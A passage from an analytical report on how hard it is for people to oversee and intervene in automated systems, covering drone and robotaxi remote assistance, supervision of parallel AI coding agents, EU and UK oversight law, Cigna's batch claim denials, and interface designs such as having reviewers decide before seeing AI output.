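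Most of the waiting happened because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for this reason while the operator sat inactive, compared with 35 seconds in a queue. Once Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the predicted fan-out fell by between 36% and 67%. The fall was smallest, at 36%, with the most automated software, where operators only had to veto actions.

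The recommendations backfired because operators who received them kept trying to perfect the schedule and stopped noticing what the drones were doing. Only three people used each kind of software, so the comparison between the four kinds is weak. The finding that operators missed a large share of problems is more credible, because that share was similar for all four.

### How busy can an operator be?

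An operator's busy time is the share of a shift spent actively perceiving, deciding or acting. Researchers often cite 70% as the limit beyond which performance suffers. Cummings and Mitchell take this figure from three earlier studies and did not test it themselves. They compared a session with 7 changes of plan to one with 13. In the busier session, drones waited longer both in queues and for the operator to notice them, and the share of waiting that went unnoticed rose from 63% to 72%. People under pressure therefore seem to lose track of other machines before they run out of time for the ones they are handling.

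Arithmetic gives another reason to leave some slack. Suppose the cleaning robots run for random periods that average 9 minutes, and each needs help for a random time that averages one minute. A standard queueing model then gives these results for one operator who notices every request at once:

| Robots | Operator's busy time | Average wait for help | Robots running at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
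| 5 | 48% | 0.5 min | 4.3 |
| 8 | 71% | 1.3 min | 6.4 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 min | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 min | 8.8 |

The waits grow faster and faster as robots are added, with no sudden change at 70%, and each extra robot contributes less. Going from ten robots to fifteen adds only 1.3 running robots and leaves the operator almost no idle time. Whether eight or ten robots is too many depends on how much harm a wait does. A two-minute wait is harmless for a cleaning robot but not for a drone over hostile territory.

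The model also leaves out fatigue, mistakes and unnoticed problems, which all strengthen the case for slack. Still, it is better to treat 70% as a warning sign than as a threshold for every job, because an operator who is busy 60% of the time with difficult decisions may be worse off than one who is busy 80% of the time with easy ones.

### Remote assistants for robotaxis

The largest commercial test of one person helping many machines is the robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel. When the car is unsure what to do, it can ask a person in a remote centre. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied by letter, as did the other six. Their assistants have different powers:

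| Company | What remote assistants may do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest a path round an obstacle | No, though a few could prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph, which has happened only in training |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, or nudge it forwards or back | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes | No |
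| Aurora | Give information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure | No |

A remote driver steers and brakes continuously, so one person can drive only one car. A remote assistant answers a question while the car stays in control and decides whether to follow the advice. Connection delays matter much less for the assistant. Waymo's signals take about 150 milliseconds one way from its US centres and about 250 from the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for advice.

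According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Waymo keeps its official ratio confidential, and the real number of vehicles per assistant is probably lower, since some cars are always charging or parked. The Chinese company WeRide reported 40 vehicles per assistant in China, up from 10 in 2024, and attributed the increase partly to software that resolves more unusual situations by itself. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports 20 vehicles per assistant for WeRide's competitor Pony.ai and only three for WeRide's own cars in Saudi Arabia.

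These ratios are not fan-outs, because they don't measure how busy the assistants are. Waymo provides more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. If every trip led to one 30-second request, an assistant would be busy 28% of the time, and three requests per trip would raise that to 85%. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

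Waymo's letter describes a pool of assistants who respond to requests from cars instead of watching particular ones. Any qualified assistant takes the next request, usually deals with it in seconds, and returns to the pool. The car often resolves the problem before anyone answers. Because the car sends the request, nobody has to notice that it is in trouble, which was the largest source of delay in the drone experiment. Like a takeover request, the arrangement works only if the car detects that it needs help. The assistant also meets each situation without having seen what led up to it.

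An assistant's wrong answer can also put people at risk. *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. The companies had all given assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

Working hours also differ widely between employers. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while those at May Mobility, another of the seven, work under seven hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the letters includes results on how either schedule affects the assistants' answers.

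### When requests arrive together

Average busy time is misleading when requests come in bursts. Suppose an assistant gets six requests an hour from cars and each takes five minutes, so she is busy half the time. If the requests arrive ten minutes apart, no car waits. If all six arrive at once, the second car waits 5 minutes, the sixth waits 25, and the average wait is 12.5 minutes, though she is still busy for only half the hour. A second assistant would cut the average wait to 5 minutes, but each would be idle for three quarters of the hour.

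A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), requests spiked, and the backlog delayed some answers and contributed to congestion.

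The total amount of work was probably modest. Even if every one of 7,000 crossings had led to a 30-second request, the requests would have taken 58 hours, or 50 minutes for each of 70 assistants. The assistants could easily have handled that if the requests had been spread over the day. The delays had serious effects because the cars were waiting in the street. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, city officials were told at a later hearing that at least three Waymo vehicles had hindered emergency services, and that one had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo said the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

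In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, called this an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car was working roughly as its designers intended by requesting human help in uncertain situations, but the company had too few people to respond when many cars needed help for the same reason at once. Missy Cummings, who had co-written the drone study 17 years earlier, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote operation.

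Companies can respond to a surge by reducing demand as well as by adding staff. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available, calls in more assistants or passes requests to another centre. Taking cars off the road probably works better before a surge than during one, when many are already stuck.

### Several AI agents at once

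Programmers have begun to supervise several AI agents at once. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's Claude website, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually opens three or four coding sessions in auto mode and checks on them when he needs to. With auto mode as the default, Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions as it did before.

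By the fan-out formula, if an agent works for 5 minutes and then needs a minute of attention, one person can supervise six agents. If each agent works for 45 minutes and still needs only a minute, she can supervise 46. But an agent that works nine times as long also produces more for her to check. If checking takes nine times as long too, she can still supervise only six (45/9 + 1). Fewer interruptions increase fan-out only to the extent that the interruptions weren't a useful part of the review.

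The finished work therefore piles up in a review queue. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Suppose an engineer has four agents, each of which finishes a task every half hour and starts the next without waiting for her. If she spends 10.8 minutes on each task, an hour's output will take her 86 minutes to check, and after a seven-hour day she will be about three hours behind. At 5.8 minutes per task, it will take 46 minutes and she will keep up. Keeping up with four agents thus pushes her towards the pace at which programmers missed the defect.

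Agents can also create a burst of work overnight. The Nuro engineer started one at 10 pm that ran until 5 am and left him three proposed code changes. He could review them one at a time because code, unlike a robotaxi at a dark junction, can wait for hours without blocking anyone. But people may rush their reviews when they start the day with a full queue.

Switching between agents also takes time and effort. An engineer who returns to a session has to remember what she asked for, find out what the agent has done since, and stop thinking about the previous session. If this takes two minutes and she visits each of four agents every 15 minutes, she spends 32 minutes of every hour on it. Visiting them every half hour reduces this to 16 minutes, but she may then take longer to notice that an agent has gone wrong.

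The races with robots offer a little evidence that switching takes more effort as the number of machines rises. Olsen and Wood calculated an index of the effort each interaction took. For the robots that bounced off obstacles, the index was 2.5 when people kept an average of 1.6 robots going, and 3.5 when they kept 4.4 going. Olsen and Wood suggest that the effort rose because people had to monitor more robots and switch between them. However, they varied the number of robots by changing the robots' speed, which may have affected the effort in other ways. Steering a robot through a maze also needs far less memory than following a programming task.

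It is harder to judge whether parallel agents leave people more or less tired. A manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that employees regard auto mode as "a weight off their shoulders" because they no longer have to monitor agents for hours. This is plausible, since watching a quiet process is tiring. But the article presents satisfied customers and reports no measurements of fatigue or missed errors. Someone who uses the freed time to run more agents may end the day as tired as before.

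These engineers also keep some work out of the automatic mode. The engineer at Nuro reviews each comment an agent writes on a colleague's code. Another, at the software company Gusto, checks every step when an agent works on live systems, where a mistake could affect much more than the task at hand.

### Side effects between processes

The fan-out formula assumes that helping one machine doesn't affect the others. Crandall and Cummings (2007) make this assumption explicit in a related analysis of robots performing independent tasks. When processes do affect one another, an intervention can cause another problem. If half of all interventions make another one necessary, each original problem requires an average of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 interventions. For the cleaning robots, this doubles the help each problem needs from one minute to two, so fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5 even if no robot has to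 wait for help. If four in five interventions led to another, each original problem would require five interventions on average, and fan-out would fall to 2.8.

Even machines with separate tasks can affect one another because they share space or time. When Olsen and Wood started all their robots in the same corner of the maze, there was too little room to get many of them moving, and fan-out was low until the researchers spread them out. In the drone simulation, moving one deadline as recommended removed a clash in the operator's schedule but sometimes created another. During the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. An assistant could give an answer that is right for one car but sends it into a street where the next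 one is stuck.

Herrmann's example of delaying appliances until the sun is back, given here with invented figures, shows how hard such effects are to foresee. A house's solar panels supply 5 kilowatts from noon to 3 pm and nothing at other times. Grid power costs €0.30 per kilowatt-hour before noon and €0.50 after 3 pm. The car needs 12 kilowatt-hours. Its charger takes whatever solar power is left over, up to 4 kilowatts, and draws the rest from the grid after 3 pm. The dishwasher, washing machine and dryer each use 1 kilowatt for two hours, and the dryer has to run after the washing machine.

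At 10 am the sky is grey, and the software is about to start the dishwasher and the washing machine on grid power. The resident delays both until noon, expecting to save the €1.20 they would have cost:

| Appliance | Software's plan | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 10 am to noon, from the grid | Noon to 2 pm, solar |
| Washing machine | 10 am to noon, from the grid | Noon to 2 pm, solar |
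| Dryer | Noon to 2 pm, solar | 2 to 4 pm, half of it from the grid |
| Car | Noon to 3 pm, solar | 10 kWh solar by 3 pm, then 2 kWh from the grid |
| Cost of grid power | €1.20 | €1.50 |

She pays 30 cents more, and the car isn't ready at 3 pm. The software's plan already used 14 of the 15 kilowatt-hours the panels produce, so she could gain almost no free power. Her two delays pushed the dryer and part of the car's charging into the most expensive hours.

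The two delays also had opposite effects, even though the washing machine and dishwasher use the same amount of electricity and she would have pressed the same button for either. Delaying only the washing machine would have saved her 10 cents, because it would have taken the dryer's place at noon and the dryer would have used the spare solar power after 2 pm. Delaying only the dishwasher would have cost her an extra 40 cents, because it would have taken power from the car.

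The resident has to know the charger's rule, the afternoon price and the order of the laundry before she can predict the result of one delay. This example supports Herrmann's view that side effects require more planning, although none of these studies measured the mental effort of an intervention at level 6. It also suggests that the number of processes matters less than how they are connected. Someone who supervises 40 independent robotaxis through short requests may have an easier job than someone who coordinates four appliances, unless all 40 cars need help at once.

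## Do laws and employers give people the time and authority to intervene?

Laws on human oversight mostly list what the overseer must be able to do and leave staffing and workloads to the employer. A robotaxi company decides how many assistants are on shift, and an insurer decides how many claims a reviewer has to check in a day. Whether a reviewer can use her powers therefore depends on her workload and on what happens to her if she overrules a system that turns out to be right.

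### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score people's credit. It divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers have to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that overseers must be able to do. Deployers have to choose the overseers, under the duties in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The last column matches each duty to Herrmann's levels, which the Act itself does not use:

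| Duty | Article | Level of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Let overseers understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | 14 | None, since this is orientation, which comes before an intervention |
| Let them stay aware of automation bias | 14 | None (orientation) |
| Let them interpret the output correctly | 14 | None (orientation) |
| Let them decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | 14 | 1 or 2 |
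| Let them intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar | 14 | 1 for a pause, 2 for taking control; a complete stop is outside the ranking |
| Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 26 | None, but every level depends on it |
| Suspend a system that may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities | 26 | Outside the ranking, because the whole system goes out of use |

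Three of the five abilities in Article 14 concern the work before an intervention. Herrmann's levels leave out this work, which often takes the most effort. The Act is vaguer about the higher levels. An overseer who can reject outputs and press a stop button seems to have what Article 14 requires, even if she can't change a threshold or try out a rule. A court could interpret the phrase "intervene in the operation" more broadly, but rules and thresholds don't appear in the list of abilities.

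Neither article mentions workload, time per case or staffing levels. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Otherwise, the Act's closest references to workload are the words "effectively" and "necessary support". A lawyer could argue that an insurance reviewer with 63 seconds per claim cannot oversee the system effectively and lacks the necessary support. The insurer could reply that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its resources.

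Providers could indirectly make review time a legal requirement, because deployers have to follow the provider's instructions for use, and providers can specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out. If a provider specified two minutes of review per case, the employer would presumably have to allow that time. But providers have little reason to specify it, since the labour a system saves is part of its appeal. The European Commission also has to write guidelines on applying both articles, and it could use them to explain whether "necessary support" includes enough time.

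Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how fast they have to work. A provider might warn about over-reliance on every screen without giving reviewers more time to think, and pathologists gave an AI's estimates more weight when they were under time pressure.

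Authority is also difficult to document. According to an article for small and medium-sized companies from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams tend to assume that an organisational chart proves they have met the duty. A chart can show who a reviewer's manager is, but not whether the reviewer can halt a system without asking that manager.

### None of these duties applies yet

As of December 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with either article. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Technical standards were late, and member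 states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

Some overseers will wait longer, because the rules apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the rules start. A private employer that installs a recruitment system in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to give its overseers training or authority under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

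### The right to ask for a person

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Because the rejected applicant starts the intervention, nobody has to watch for errors, but the applicant has to suspect one and be willing to argue.

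The word "solely" gives companies a reason to involve an employee in every decision, even one who does very little, because they can then argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. The applicant may then lose the right to demand a proper review. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2018, which require more than a token gesture from a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Baum and Laux still consider the wording weaker than that of the AI Act, because Article 22 depends on whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 requires the oversight to be effective. In their view, someone who isn't part of each decision but is ready and able to correct it may protect people better than someone who has to approve every decision and does it without thinking.

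The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a clerk signs off on the final decision.

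The court set no percentage for "strongly", and the rate of agreement with the AI would be a poor test. If an AI system is right in 98% of cases, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 98% of the time, and a careless one slightly more often. Records of how long the reviewer spent on each case and whether they opened the file are better evidence, particularly for cases where the AI was wrong.

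The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The word "meaningful" makes it harder to rely on a token reviewer, but the Act sets no minimum time or level of authority for reviewers. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows more decisions without any human involvement than before, provided that people can find out about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

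### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found that they relied on abilities people mostly don't have. Reviewers are supposed to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but in the experiments Green reviewed, people often followed bad advice and overruled good advice.

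His more serious charge is that such policies legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a benefits office wants to use software that wrongly accuses 5% of claimants of fraud. The office would have to explain why that error rate is acceptable, but if it appoints a reviewer, it can answer that an official checks every accusation. That answer helps the office justify the software even if the official catches only a few of the errors and so does little to protect claimants.

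The reviewer may also take the blame. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the responsibility for a failure, as the front of a car absorbs a collision, while the faulty system stays in use. They consider this a particular danger of treating human involvement as a safeguard without looking at what the person can do. Human involvement can fail for several reasons they list, including too little power, too little time to react, too little support and a lack of courage. The employer controls the first three and has some control over the fourth.

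Green's proposal would put the burden of proof on government bodies instead of reviewers. A government body would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve it.

The best reply to Green is that oversight doesn't have to depend on one reviewer. Baum and Laux describe layers in which one person monitors individual decisions, another looks for patterns across many decisions, and a third checks that the organisation follows the law. The wording of Article 14 also supports this reply, since it requires effective oversight, and a provider can't meet that requirement merely by giving a person a role. But much of Green's argument still stands, because the added layers are a form of institutional oversight, and Baum and Laux accept that the layers don't remove the frontline reviewer's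 conflict between running a process and judging it.

Later research, such as the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command, mostly supports Green's claim about ability. The main counterexample is the hotline workers in Allegheny County, who had their own information and time to look things up. This suggests Green is right about mass review but too pessimistic about reviewers in better conditions. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, since supporting it would take evidence that institutions adopt worse systems, or keep them longer, because a reviewer is nominally in charge.

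### Permission, blame and paperwork

Herrmann and Sabine Pfeiffer argue that employers have to keep "the organization in the loop" as well as a human. Their example is predictive maintenance. In Herrmann's summary, many employees will dare to ignore a warning only if their organisation protects or even encourages that choice. Managers therefore have to specify who may intervene, how, and under which conditions. Team leaders have to prepare people to intervene, and colleagues and supervisors should give them credit when they do.

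The reason becomes clear from what the pump operator risks. Suppose, as before, that a needless replacement costs €4,000 and an unexpected breakdown costs €30,000 more than a planned replacement. Over several years she gets 100 warnings that each have only a 5% chance of being right:

| If she rejects all 100 warnings | Effect on the company |
|---|---|
| 95 needless replacements avoided | €380,000 saved |
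| 5 unexpected breakdowns | €150,000 lost |
| Total | €230,000 saved |

Rejecting the warnings is right for the company. But people at the plant will hear about the five breakdowns and know she ignored a warning before each, and they won't notice the 95 pumps that kept running. If her manager judges her by the breakdowns, she is safer accepting every warning. To support her, the manager has to review all 100 decisions and judge each by what she knew at the time.

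Requiring reviewers to justify overrides can have a similar effect. Suppose the insurance reviewer overrides the AI on 15 of her 400 claims a day and has to spend five minutes explaining each override. The explanations take 75 minutes, which reduces her time for each claim from 63 seconds to 52. She can regain that time by overriding less. The requirement might also stop some of her mistaken overrides, and Herrmann wants employees to record their reasons so that the team can learn from them. But she can still accept an AI decision with one click, even when she hasn't read the claim. An employer could count the time for explanations as part of the job, or ask for a reason for some of the acceptances too.

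The need for authority probably grows with the level of intervention. A clerk who delays one order affects one customer, so a general permission may be enough. If she changes a rule for the next month, other departments may have to adapt, and she needs to know whether she is allowed to impose that on them. In Herrmann's example, a resident overrides a burglar alarm, and the security company has to be able to verify that the resident did it. He also expects managers to review whether interventions were reasonable and to rule out those that would break a contract or a law.

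Herrmann treats it as obvious that workers need permission to reject an AI's outputs and reports no measurements of this. Some workers reject outputs without much encouragement. Doctors dismiss most drug alerts, and packers at Alibaba ignored the box their software specified when another was easier to use. In both cases, rejecting the output saves effort and rarely gets the worker into trouble. Herrmann's argument is more convincing where rejecting an output takes longer than accepting it, or where a mistake would be traced to the person who rejected it.

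### Denying a claim in 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of a review that took almost no time is from Cigna, a US health insurer. Laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's reviews, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. They found that its doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, including 121,000 denied by one doctor, and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

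The software, called PXDX, compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the program marked the claim for denial. Doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds. Although PXDX wasn't a learning system, the doctors had the same role as someone who reviews an AI's decisions. Rejecting a denial would have been a level 1 intervention, but a doctor who hadn't seen the file had no basis for doing so.

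Issuing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each, or the full working time of about 36 doctors for two months. Alan Muney, the executive who developed the system, told the reporters that individual review would have meant hiring many more doctors and would not be efficient.

The figures for one test suggest that the denials saved money only because nobody reviewed them properly. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. According to former executives, processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, which is more than the denial would have saved. The case is close to what Green describes, since a doctor's signature let the company treat a computer's output as a medical decision.

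Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. A doctor who opened files would have looked slower than colleagues who didn't. The reporting does not mention a fixed quota or a penalty for slow work, so the scorecards are evidence of pressure but not compulsion.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. One patient who appealed was a doctor. Cigna had called his $350 blood test medically unnecessary, and it rejected his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

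Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether the patient receives care. Muney defended the list as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, some for care that was unnecessary or harmful.

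Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse it of using the algorithm to deny thousands of claims at once "without meaningful medical review". A federal judge let part of the case go ahead in March 2025, but found that none of the six plaintiffs had stated enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He allowed them to amend that claim. A separate suit over the same system is under way in Connecticut, where Cigna argued that the plaintiffs were relying on a "misleading" news article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

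By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained in the California case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for more time to question one last company representative. They proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October 2026 to represent all affected patients, and that written arguments on that request continue until March 2027. The judge had already set the trial for 30 November 2027, so a verdict on whether 1.2 seconds can count as a medical review is at least a year away.

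## Which designs reduce the effort of intervening, and do they work?

Cigna's doctors could sign denials without opening a patient's file. To intervene instead, a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, act, and return the process to normal. Designers can make each step easier, but doing so sometimes makes another step harder.

### Acting and returning to normal

Herrmann proposes a button for truck drivers whose brake assistants react to merging cars. Pressing it pauses the assistant for a preset time, after which the assistant switches itself back on and signals that it has done so. The design mainly saves the effort of returning to normal, because the driver doesn't have to remember to turn the assistant back on. The system could also end the pause early if continuing it became dangerous.

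If the pause lasts ten minutes and the junction takes 20 seconds, the truck drives on for more than nine minutes without protection. If the pause lasts 15 seconds, the assistant may brake in the middle of the manoeuvre. Herrmann wants managers to check whether such times are too long or too short. Ending the pause once the truck has passed the junction would avoid the problem, if the system can recognise the junction.

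Schmidt and Herrmann derived six principles for intervention interfaces from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's well-known rules for interface design. The table adds the part of the effort each one should reduce, with invented examples:

| Principle | Effort it should reduce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable behaviour | Noticing | A car normally takes the same route to work, so a detour stands out |
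| Visible options | Acting | The heating display offers "warm until midnight" when guests stay late |
| Safe exploration, for instance through previews | Judging | A clerk sees which orders a new rule would change before she switches it on |
| Easy reversal | Returning | One button cancels a false burglar alarm and tells the security company |
| Low demands on attention | Noticing | A hall light works by itself and needs attention only when someone wants it to stay on |
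| A clear display of who controls what | Acting and returning | The dashboard shows that the driver sets the speed while the car steers |

Some of these principles conflict. A system that demands little attention gives little feedback, but people need feedback to notice unexpected behaviour. Showing who is in control is also difficult. When the driver of an autonomous car presses the accelerator and then lifts her foot, she may want to slow down or to let the car choose the speed again. If the car misinterprets this, she and the car may each leave the speed to the other.

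These proposed designs have not been tested. Herrmann notes that no complete intervention interface exists yet and that no empirical study has derived the requirements for one. Earlier experiments offer indirect evidence. Some people in Huang and Cakmak's experiment expected the heating to turn itself off, so changes that end by themselves would suit them. Previews look less promising, since people repairing smart-home rules rarely consulted a display of past effects.

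A button that simplifies intervening makes both good and bad interventions easier. For example, the car-parts merchants whose overrides reduced profits needed better judgment more than a faster way to override.

### Deciding before seeing the AI output

Some designs meant to improve judgment deliberately add effort. One makes reviewers record their own answer before the AI output appears, so they can't skip forming a view. The insurance reviewer skipped this step to save 20 seconds a claim.

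Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded a diagnosis first, then saw the AI's assessment and could change their minds:

| Result | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
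| Correct on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct on the clearest findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct on the clearest findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which they rated the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's assessment were less influenced by it than the other group, but they resisted good advice as well as bad. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the assessment, although the AI alone was right 94% of the time, more often than either group.

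On the clearest findings, going first lowered accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. If these figures hold, the gain outweighs the loss only when the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings, since 2 × ⅔ = 4 × ⅓. This AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. Going first could still be worthwhile if following a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one. A study of 19 people is too small to confirm these differences, so the calculation can help identify what to measure, but it can't establish which method is better.

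The radiologists who went first took no longer than the other group. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, although individuals varied widely. But those who went first were less satisfied. Asked whether the AI had made them faster, they gave an average of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also seemed less willing to use such a tool at work, though that difference was not statistically clear. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption.

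The method also made little difference for findings that needed urgent care, where a mistake would be most serious. Radiologists reported 67% of the urgent findings the AI flagged when they saw its assessment from the start, and 65% when they made their own assessment first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked more carefully at the urgent findings whichever method they used.

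*Thinking Twice* (2026), a newer experiment on generative AI with 130 people, had more encouraging results. Those who attempted the task alone before using the AI did better than those who had it from the start and those who never had it. Their answers improved after they consulted the AI, and they wrote more prompts. Unlike the radiologists, who received a fixed assessment, they could question the AI, which may have given them a better reason to reconsider.

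Giving an opinion first offers limited protection when people are in a hurry. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had already given their own estimates, yet time pressure raised the weight of the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight of their own from 0.57 to 0.50. The insurance reviewer could save time more simply by entering any answer to make the AI output appear.

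### Prompts that force reflection

Deciding first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people at the moment of decision to make them think analytically. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people online. The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The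 three forcing designs did not clearly differ from one another, so the table combines them. The percentages are for picking the ingredient to replace:

| Result | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I found this task difficult" (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
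| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Forcing people to pause more than tripled their success on meals where the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Their overall success barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people were right on about 72% of the other meals when they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with the forcing designs. As with the radiologists, acting more independently seems to have made people miss out on some of the AI's good advice.

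People did not find the task harder with the forcing designs, but they did find the system more complex. Across all the designs, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An employer who chooses software based on reviewers' preferences may therefore choose the version that leads them to accept the AI's output more uncritically.

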